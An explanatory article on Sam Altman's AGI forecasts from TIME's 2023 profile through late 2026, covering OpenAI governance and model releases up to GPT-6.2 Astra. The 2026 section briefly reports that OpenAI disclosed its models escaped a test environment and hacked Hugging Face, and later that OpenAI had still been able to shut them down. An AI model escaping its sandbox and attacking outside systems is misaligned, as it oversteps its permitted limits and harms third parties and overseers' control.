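# Sam Altman's AGI statements in TIME's 2023 CEO of the Year profile, and what followed

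## What Altman told TIME in late 2023

Sam Altman became chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in March 2019. TIME magazine named him its CEO of the Year on 6 December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI's board had fired him and one week after he had formally returned. The accompanying profile, *2023 CEO of the Year* (Bajekal and Perrigo, 2023), reported that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most things, could arrive within four or five years.

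### Background

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk feared that Google would dominate AI, and wanted a lab that answered to humanity rather than shareholders. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

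Donations did not cover the computing power this needed. By 2019 OpenAI had collected only $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft became the largest investor, with $13 billion by late 2023.

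On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and the directors gave no examples. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Sutskever changed sides. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Fortune (2023) reported that the return became official on 29 November, under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only holdover. Microsoft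 got a non-voting observer.

### How TIME made the profile

Naina Bajekal and Billy Perrigo interviewed Altman three times and talked to more than 20 people in his circle. One interview was on 8 November, two days after OpenAI's first developer conference and nine days before he was fired. The last was on 30 November, his second official day back. The profile doesn't give a date for the other. TIME (2023), introducing a podcast about the profile, said the two reporters had spoken with Altman and the people around him "for months". Felsenthal published two interview sessions from early May 2023 in *Read TIME’s Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, but it is unclear whether those count among the three.

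Only some of what Altman told TIME has a firm date. He said on 8 November, when his job looked secure, that the risk of human extinction was low and falling. He said on 30 November that OpenAI felt "stronger and more unified". His criticism of the old governance must date from after his return, since it would make no sense earlier. The AGI forecast is undated, so readers can't tell from the profile whether he made it before or after the firing. His remarks on abundance, on OpenAI caring more than others about a good outcome, and on having accelerated the race are also undated.

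Altman added to these statements on 12 December, when Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, interviewed him on stage at the magazine's "A Year in TIME" event. TIME published a short write-up, and a video on Dailymotion includes the full transcript. The write-up and the transcript differ in one place that is relevant to the forecast.

### The forecast

The forecast takes up one sentence of a very long article. Bajekal and Perrigo wrote that Altman thinks AGI "could be reached sometime in the next four or five years", and they explained AGI in passing as "a system that surpasses humans in most regards". Both phrases are the reporters' wording. They had talked with Altman at length and probably got his view about right, but without his own words, readers can't tell whether he attached a probability to the forecast or had a particular definition of AGI in mind.

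The 2023 window opened with the profile on 6 December 2023 and closes four to five years later, between December 2027 and December 2028. AGI at any point before then would fit the estimate. If Altman gave the estimate in one of the earlier interviews, the dates move by a few weeks or months, which hardly matters for such a round figure. The word "could" matters more, because saying that AGI could arrive by 2028 is not predicting that it will. Reaching 2029 without AGI would therefore count against the forecast but would not strictly refute it.

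Much also depends on which definition of AGI is used. Under the charter, a system must be highly autonomous, meaning that it works without a person steering it, and it is compared with humans only on economically valuable work. TIME's wording doesn't require autonomy, and "most regards" includes many things that nobody is paid to do. AI systems that could do most of the economy's jobs unaided but were very bad at friendship, humour and many other things people do outside work would be AGI under the charter, but might not be under TIME's definition. A chatbot that beat people at most kinds of question but needed someone to direct every step could arguably meet TIME's definition, but would not meet the charter's. Neither definition specifies what "most" is a share of, such as tasks, hours or wages. The charter's definition, read literally, also includes the physical work of nurses and builders,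 which makes it harder to meet than it may first appear.

OpenAI also used more than one definition of AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its strategy essay, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to TIME's wording than to the charter's. TIME's reporters may have drawn on the essay, since both it and the profile describe AGI turbocharging the global economy. Although the essay's definition doesn't mention autonomy, OpenAI was still pursuing it. At the developer conference on 6 November, Altman announced that the company was moving toward "agents", AI systems that act in the world on a user's behalf.

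The profile comes closest to explaining why Altman expected AGI so soon in a story about a June evening in 2019. OpenAI's researchers had been measuring how a model's capabilities grow with the computing power used to train it, a relationship known as scaling laws, and the results came out as "perfect, smooth graphs", in Altman's words. If such curves continue, a lab can improve its models fairly predictably by spending more on computing. The researchers standing outside the office that night concluded that AGI was probably coming sooner than any of them had thought. The curves are a better reason to expect steady progress than to expect AGI in four or five years, because they do not show which level of capability would amount to AGI. Bajekal and Perrigo reminded readers of the industry's hype over virtual reality and cryptocurrency, and wrote that progress might slow and the promises about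 AGI might come to nothing.

At the December event, Altman said that "predictions are often wrong". TIME's write-up puts the remark last, as a qualification to his hope that the world would be in an "unbelievably better place" by the end of the decade. In the transcript on Dailymotion, the remark comes first. Jacobs had asked whether AI was good or bad for the media, and Altman answered that no one knows what happens next, though he expected more good than bad. He expressed his optimism about the decade some three and a half minutes later, when asked what AGI would mean for the people in the room. Jacobs prefaced that question by recalling that Altman had said he couldn't predict the future, so the caveat was not only about the media. But it was not a comment on the four or five years, and Altman put no date on AGI that evening.

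Altman expected AI to advance in stages from ChatGPT, which he called "not very good". Each person would next have the equivalent of the world's best chief of staff, then a company of 20 or 50 experts working well together, and finally a company of 10,000 experts in every field. The last stage sounds like AGI by any definition, though he did not call it that.

### The mission and the race

During a walk through OpenAI's offices, the reporters asked Altman whether a vision of the future connected his investments. "Abundance. That's it," he answered. He meant cheap and plentiful intelligence and energy, which he thought would help people more than anything else he could think of. He paired the two again at the December event. He had also invested about $385 million of his own money in Helion, a nuclear-fusion company.

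A former OpenAI employee told TIME that it mattered more than anything who built AGI first. On this person's account, people at OpenAI believed that somebody would build the technology regardless, so OpenAI had to win the race to control how it entered society. "The safety mission requires that you win," the former employee said. Altman disputed that OpenAI needed to outpace its rivals, but he also said, "I think we care about a good AGI outcome more than others." These positions are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI does care more than its competitors, it matters quite a lot who gets there first.

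Both of them could find support in OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. A company that had to win could not sincerely promise this, which favours Altman's reading. But OpenAI also wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. And the promise takes effect only once OpenAI judges a rival to be value-aligned, a judgment that leaders who think they care more than everybody else seem unlikely to reach.

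Altman told TIME that "we definitely accelerated the race", as other companies spent billions of dollars trying to catch up after the release of ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4. In its charter, OpenAI had listed a race without time for safety precautions as one of its main worries. It justified releasing its systems anyway with a doctrine called "iterative deployment", which held that releasing AI while it was still fairly crude would give the public time to adapt and let OpenAI build better safeguards by watching how people used it. Some people had objected that this would feed an arms race. Seven staff members who disagreed with the company's course left in 2021 and founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. The doctrine was also good for business, as OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman more or less conceded when he said that building a product was a way to raise capital.

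The profile ends with Altman discussing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He said building it would be "a society-wide project" and "far bigger than any one company", and that OpenAI wanted to be "one of the shapers". That is a more modest role than the one the former employee described, although Altman also expected OpenAI to have a say "no matter what", unless it made a very bad mistake.

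In the interview of 8 November, Altman said that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was low and had fallen over the past year. He credited growing awareness of the risks and governments' apparent willingness to coordinate, and saw both as results of iterative deployment. He called the odds "nonzero" but "low if we can take all the right actions". His estimate depends heavily on those actions, but the profile doesn't list them, give a figure for the risk, or estimate what happens if people fail to take them. He had sounded more worried in May, when he told a US Senate hearing that the technology could "go quite wrong". At the December event he dwelt on a nearer danger. An AI that had read everything a person ever wrote online, he said, could send that person a single tailored message, at exactly the right moment, to change their mind before an election.

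### Governance and trust

In June 2023, five months before he was fired, Altman pointed to the board as a reason not to worry about him. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told a Bloomberg conference, in a remark TIME quoted in the profile. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* gives a longer version, in which he answered "You shouldn't" when asked whether the world should trust him, noted that he had no super-voting shares, and said that the governance of the technology "belongs to humanity as a whole".

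Then the board did fire him, and within days he had his job back. To Bajekal and Perrigo, this suggested that the accountability had been "a mirage". The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board agreed to an independent investigation of Altman's conduct and of the decision to fire him, for which it hired the law firm WilmerHale, according to Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Still, the legal power to dismiss a chief executive proved to be of little use when the employees could leave together for Microsoft. Besides their loyalty, the employees had a financial reason to want him back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale might not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. The three independent directors had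 no financial stake. OpenAI had arranged this to keep their judgment impartial, but it also left them with little influence over people who did have a stake.

Whether the board was right to act depends on how Altman had behaved, and the people TIME spoke to disagreed sharply about that. Four who had worked with him called him slippery and said he sometimes misled or deceived others. Two sources who knew the board's proceedings said he was a skilled manipulator who had repeatedly been told that he was sometimes dishonest to make people think he agreed with them. One of them saw "a clear pattern" of "really seeking power in an extreme way", but insisted that Altman was not an evil genius and did care about the mission. The most specific allegation concerns Toner, who had published an academic paper in October that Altman took as criticism of OpenAI's safety efforts. Two people said he tried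 to push her off the board and told one director that another wanted her out immediately, which was false. They said this was one of several incidents that had cost him the directors' trust, and did not itself set off the firing.

All of these critics are anonymous, and the four and the two may overlap. Altman's defenders mostly gave their names, but they were hardly neutral. Ron Conway, an investor and one of Altman's mentors, called the firing reckless and dismissed the board's grounds as "nitpicky" and "not even close to fireable offenses". The board had published no specifics, so it is hard to know which offenses he was judging. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, compared Altman to Steve Jobs. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company still stood behind Altman, who wrote of "real misunderstandings" with the directors. People with knowledge of the proceedings told TIME that the board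 could not share its examples for legal and confidentiality reasons. That may be true, but it meant outsiders had to rely on anonymous critics and on friends of Altman who had a stake in the matter.

Altman did not try to save OpenAI's old structure. "Clearly the current thing was not good," he told TIME after his return, though he maintained that the capped-profit design had been "the least bad idea" under discussion in 2019. He had no replacement in mind. If an oracle told him which structure was best for humanity, he said, "that'd be great." In his message to staff on his formal return, he left the job of improving governance to the three new directors (Altman and Taylor).

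Altman was blunter on stage on 12 December. Jacobs asked how anyone could trust OpenAI or its leader after the company had nearly destroyed itself. Altman replied that OpenAI had always said it did not want a small set of people to control AGI, and "we clearly got that wrong". He added that if the company did not improve its governance and the way it interacts with the world, "people shouldn't" (TIME's write-up adds "[trust OpenAI]"). Jacobs then read out Musk's description of the company as closed-source, profit-maximizing and effectively under Microsoft's control. Altman rejected all of it and said OpenAI was "certainly not controlled by Microsoft". He did not describe what better governance would look like, or who besides OpenAI would decide when it was good enough to earn trust.

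## How his forecasts for AGI changed from 2024 to 2026

In the three years after the TIME profile, Altman often talked about AGI but gave a date for it in only two statements. In January 2025 he said it would probably come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, just after the 2023 window closes. In August 2026 he said OpenAI would have it internally by the end of that year. Otherwise he mostly gave dates for superintelligence or research milestones, or said AGI was close without saying when it would arrive.

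| Date | Venue | Prediction | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future" | None |
| September 2024 | Blog, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 (2,000 days) to December 2032 (3,000 days) |
| December 2024 | DealBook Summit | AGI sooner than most people think | None |
| January 2025 | Bloomberg Businessweek | AGI "probably" during Trump's term | January 2029 |
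| January 2025 | Blog, *Reflections* | First AI agents may "join the workforce" | 2025 |
| June 2025 | Blog, *The Gentle Singularity* | Systems with novel insights (likely); robots doing real-world tasks (possible) | 2026; 2027 |
| September 2025 | Die Welt | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI livestream | AI research intern; automated AI researcher | September 2026; March 2028 |
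| December 2025 | OpenAI, *Ten years* | Superintelligence "almost certain" | December 2035 |
| August 2026 | TIME | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| December 2026 | The a16z Show | "On the eve of the singularity" | None |

### 2024: sooner, but less important

Altman was vaguer at Davos in January 2024 than he had been with TIME a few weeks earlier. He said AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", and that it would change the world and people's jobs much less than everyone thought. That July, Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had drawn up a five-tier scale to track its progress towards AGI. The scale, which has no dates, runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization, much like the company of 10,000 experts that Altman had described to TIME.

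In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that superintelligence was conceivable within ten years. He gave a slightly shorter estimate on 23 September 2024 in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024). The essay argued that deep learning, the method behind systems like ChatGPT, gets predictably better with scale, and that this had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", Altman wrote, adding that it might take longer. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) quoted the line. If "a few" means two or three, the period ends between March 2030 and December 2032. That is consistent with his 2023 AGI forecast, since it leaves one to five years between AGI and superintelligence.

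At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". He expected the larger changes later, during the long period between AGI and superintelligence. The headline of Heath's story in The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, seems fair, because in late 2023 OpenAI was still describing AGI as something that would turbocharge the global economy. AGI is easier to reach if most people will hardly notice it, but it is also harder to tell whether it has happened.

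### 2025: milestones in place of AGI

Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. In the TIME profile, it "could" arrive by about the same date, so he had become more confident but kept roughly the same timeline. In *Reflections*, a blog post from the same week as the Bloomberg interview, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The traditional understanding is the definition in OpenAI's charter, which TIME had included in its profile. Altman gave no date for AGI in the post, but he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce.

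Two weeks later, Altman responded to rumours on X that OpenAI already had AGI, which had spread partly because its own employees had been posting excited hints. He said the company would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

In February, Altman loosened the definition in *Three Observations*. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" but wrote that it generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Unlike the AGI in OpenAI's charter, such a system does not have to outperform people or work autonomously. In a footnote, Altman denied that he was reinterpreting OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, in which AGI had a legal meaning.

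*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, comes closest to a timetable. Altman wrote that 2025 had already brought agents that do "real cognitive work", that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He did not include AGI in this timetable. He wrote that the takeoff had started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. If he is right, there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives, in which case a forecast of that day could not be judged right or wrong.

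In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said companies and individuals all defined it differently, and what mattered was that the models kept getting more capable. The following month he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune (2025) reported. Computers have for decades done things that people cannot, so he presumably meant something much closer to superintelligence.

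On 28 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an AI system that worked at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail". March 2028 is four years and three months after the profile, inside the 2023 window, so he had in effect replaced his AGI forecast with a narrower one for about the same date. An automated AI researcher would not have to be AGI under the charter, because AI research is a single occupation and a tiny part of the economy. But if it led to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, such systems might be able to do the work of other occupations quite soon afterwards.

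In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), which marked the company's tenth anniversary in December, he wrote that OpenAI was "almost certain" to build superintelligence in ten more years, which means by the end of 2035. This need not conflict with "a few thousand days", since he could think superintelligence possible by 2030 and nearly certain by 2035.

### 2026: "basically", "spiritual" and "not quite yet"

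Early in 2026, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though no big one. The Verge reported both remarks in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He had taken back most of his claim, since a system that still needs a lot of breakthroughs is not very close to finished. In February he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

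By July he was making a stronger claim, telling the podcast Relentless, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. An expert named Jackson told Fortune (2026) that escaping was only part of what a singularity would involve. The models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves, and OpenAI had still been able to shut them down.

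Altman gave his most precise AGI forecast to TIME, which had also published his 2023 forecast. He told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI before 2027, though it was "not quite yet" there. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people looking back in two years might see this as the moment when AGI was created. Altman's optimism rested at least partly on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". But the charter's definition of AGI doesn't mention invention, and a system could be very good at inventing things and still be unable to do most jobs.

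This forecast falls at least a year before the end of the window he gave in 2023. It is also much harder for anyone else to check, because the system only has to exist inside OpenAI, where outsiders may not be able to examine it, and Altman decides whether it counts.

When OpenAI launched Astra a week later, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was the second OpenAI leader in a year to call AGI spiritual when pressed on whether the company had built it.

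At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, Altman said the company had reached the first of his research targets "a few weeks ago". "We now have an AI research intern," he said. His colleague Tejal Patwardhan said OpenAI's models could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. The claim came on schedule and the figure seems about right for an intern, but OpenAI assessed its own models, and the term "intern" doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must complete or how hard they must be. The models also failed, or needed help with, up to two-thirds of the tasks, even though AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models good at this work.

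In November a clip from a Semafor conference went viral as proof that Altman had declared AGI. The interviewer had asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. Altman replied that it was hard to draw a clear line, just as nobody could say that AGI did not exist before and now suddenly did. People who shared the clip left out the rest of his answer, in which he said that OpenAI was using its AI to speed up work on the next models but had "absolutely not" let AI design and improve its successors without human supervision. According to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现* (2026), a Chinese report on the mix-up, he added that OpenAI could have gone further but had slowed down because it could not be sure doing so was safe.

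On 1 December he told an Amazon conference that AI progress would keep accelerating through 2027, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). On The a16z Show of 6 December, he agreed with what he called "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He said that the next models, with a lot of computing power, would invent previously impossible things, from new chips to perhaps space elevators or nanobots, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. In July, however, he had said that the singularity was already here. He also said that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, as Sanders (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, although in 2023 he had been willing to forecast almost that far ahead.

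No press report of these last three appearances has Altman saying that OpenAI now has the system he promised TIME. At Semafor he almost denied that anyone could identify the moment it arrives. His deadline is 31 December 2026, so the forecast is still open.

### Can the forecast fail?

Critics complain that the meaning of AGI keeps changing, so Altman can never be wrong. They also say that he runs a company that always needs money, and that optimism attracts investors. TechSpot pointed out that he predicted superintelligence in "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. In *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, Al-Sibai described the claim in *Reflections* as "a fresh pitch". Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term. He put much of the blame on OpenAI, which had spent years giving the term significance and had even written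 it into its contract with Microsoft.

The first complaint is right about the later forecasts. Between 2018 and 2026 the definition of AGI changed from outperforming people at most valuable work to matching them in many fields, and then to whatever Altman would call AGI. The complaint is much less damaging to the 2023 forecast, because anyone can test that forecast against a fixed definition. If no AI system can do most economically valuable work better than people and without their direction at the end of 2028, then AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it will not have arrived in four or five years, whatever the company calls its products by then. TIME's 2023 definition is looser, but AI could fall short of that too.

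The second complaint is a good reason to discount Altman's word, but it can't show that he is wrong. His record is also more mixed than the complaint implies. He denied having AGI in January 2025, when the rumours were flattering, and he withdrew the Forbes claim within days. In September 2026 he told Axios that "from here on" progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026), and by November he was calling for limits on AI. Investors do not usually want to hear that a company will slow down, although a warning that the models are almost too powerful can also serve as advertising.

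Altman says that the term "AGI" has become vague and that concrete milestones are more useful. He has a point, because AI systems became superhuman at some things while they were still poor at others, which made a single threshold hard to find. But he has not followed his own advice very consistently. A year after telling CNBC that AGI was not a useful term, he used it in his most precise forecast yet.

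Some of his milestones are easy to check. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, and they arrived that year. Patwardhan said that by September, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades. The milestones still ahead are robots that do real-world tasks, by the end of 2027, and an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. The automated researcher is the best remaining test because outsiders could check whether OpenAI's research continues without human researchers, if the company gave them access. His forecast that agents would "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 is harder to score because he never said how much change would count as material.

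OpenAI has also begun to promote perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman backed it as their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Other labs can compute perplexity too, but it has the same weakness as the smooth curves that impressed OpenAI's researchers in 2019, because nobody knows which score amounts to AGI.

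### How other forecasters compare

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), appeared a month after the TIME profile. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

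Altman was more optimistic than that, but by less than the apparent gap of about twenty years. The researchers were judging "every task", while the charter and TIME require only "most". Altman had also said only that AGI "could" arrive, which someone who gives it a 10% chance by 2027 can also say. He clearly differed from the researchers only once he added "probably" in January 2025.

The survey's numbers are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for tasks. But the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey a year before, so the researchers' forecasts were moving quickly toward Altman's.

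Some forecasters have projected faster progress than Altman. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers during 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The first milestone comes before Altman's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The second comes at about the time the 2023 window begins to close, when AI in this scenario would already be well past AGI.

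These authors don't sell AI, so the fundraising complaint doesn't apply to them. But their scenario describes only one way things could go, and several of them thought AI this capable would probably arrive after 2027. In the scenario, AI companies also press ahead with automating their own research, but by November 2026 Altman was saying that OpenAI had already slowed its work on self-improving AI.

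## What OpenAI built after the profile

When TIME named Altman its CEO of the Year, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, released in March 2023. It could describe images, write mostly reliable code and ace standardized tests, and ChatGPT had 100 million users. Bajekal and Perrigo reported that OpenAI was expected to release more capable models in 2024 and was moving toward agents. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, more importantly, o1 that September. It released its first general-purpose agent in January 2025, fourteen months after Altman announced the plan.

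### Reasoning models

Earlier chatbots began answering at once and did little more work on a hard question than on an easy one. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem first. The model attempted many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthened the ways of reasoning that led to good answers. Through this training, o1 learned to write out long chains of intermediate steps, notice mistakes and try another approach when stuck. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American high-school mathematics exam at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

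OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily the longer it was allowed to think. The smooth graphs that had excited its researchers in 2019 were about the computing power used in training. Now the company could also improve the model's answers by using more computing power on each question.

OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. While reasoning, o3 could search the web, run code and examine images, so it could check its guesses. This kind of training works best when a computer can grade the answer, which is probably one reason the models improved faster at mathematics and programming than at work that calls for judgment.

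### The first agents

Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, took screenshots of web pages and then clicked and typed as a person would. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, its underlying model succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 72% for people. Deep research, released in February, spent up to half an hour reading websites and then wrote a report with citations.

Codex, released in May 2025, has mattered most. A programmer describes a job, and Codex works on it in an isolated copy of the project, editing files and running tests until it has a change for the programmer to review. Software suits agents well because tests quickly show whether a change works. By 2026 OpenAI was turning Codex into an agent for general office work. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that a colleague in communications had connected it to Slack and email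 to go through feedback. He admitted that people who weren't software engineers still found it hard to use.

### GPT-5 and the disappointment

OpenAI released GPT-5 to both free users and subscribers on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT now used a router to choose, for each question, between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. Altman said that using GPT-5 felt like talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic.

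Many users disagreed. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, and people who liked GPT-4o's warmer manner wanted it back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Altman said on X that the router had broken on launch day, making the model seem "way dumber" than it was. OpenAI fixed the router, raised usage limits and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A week later Altman admitted to reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

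The critics were right that GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on o3, which was less than four months old. It was a very large improvement on GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of that gain gradually, in earlier models. That was how iterative deployment was supposed to work, and it left the company with few surprises for GPT-5's release.

### How OpenAI lost its lead

In 2023 TIME called OpenAI the field's front runner but warned that it might not stay there. In August 2026 Altman conceded that it had not. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he told TIME, according to eWeek. He said "we fell behind where we wanted to be" in product direction and in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data before being taught to reason or follow instructions.

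Earlier in the year, Brockman had told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions, but that the company had neglected the messy code that real businesses use until it got serious about it in the middle of 2025. Anthropic had meanwhile made Claude Code a leading tool for developers. Brockman thought OpenAI had "caught up" and said people tended to prefer its models in direct comparisons. But by August 2026, Anthropic's reported annualized revenue exceeded $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek. OpenAI began winding down its video app Sora and its Atlas browser and moved their resources to Codex.

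OpenAI also did more pre-training. Brockman described a forthcoming model, code-named Spud, as a new base for later improvements and the product of "maybe two years worth of research". By the summer of 2026 the company's main model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered both Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. The model was strong at advanced mathematics but completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

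### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It trained the model on more than 100,000 specialized chips in Texas, its largest training run so far, and for the first time gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI initially gave access to a limited set of organizations because Astra was its first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI then extended access to paying subscribers and began rolling GPT-6 out to all ChatGPT users on 7 October.

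Astra's main practical advance is in operating software. It can lay out a circuit board in a design program or draft a tax return from a wage form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an AutomationBench score of 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by software practitioners with early access, describes the model as a "fully capable" AI engineer that could train other models, deploy whole systems and direct agents under it.

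Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted.

Astra also did not clearly restore OpenAI's lead. OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Yet in OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. The research group Epoch AI combines tests differently and put Astra narrowly ahead, by 166 to 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software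 engineering* attributes that lead to mathematics and reports that Astra still trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Two reasonable averages rank the models in opposite order, so the models are probably close to level overall.

OpenAI's current top model is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026 along with a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), about twelve times the figure in the TIME profile.

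### Mathematics from unreleased models

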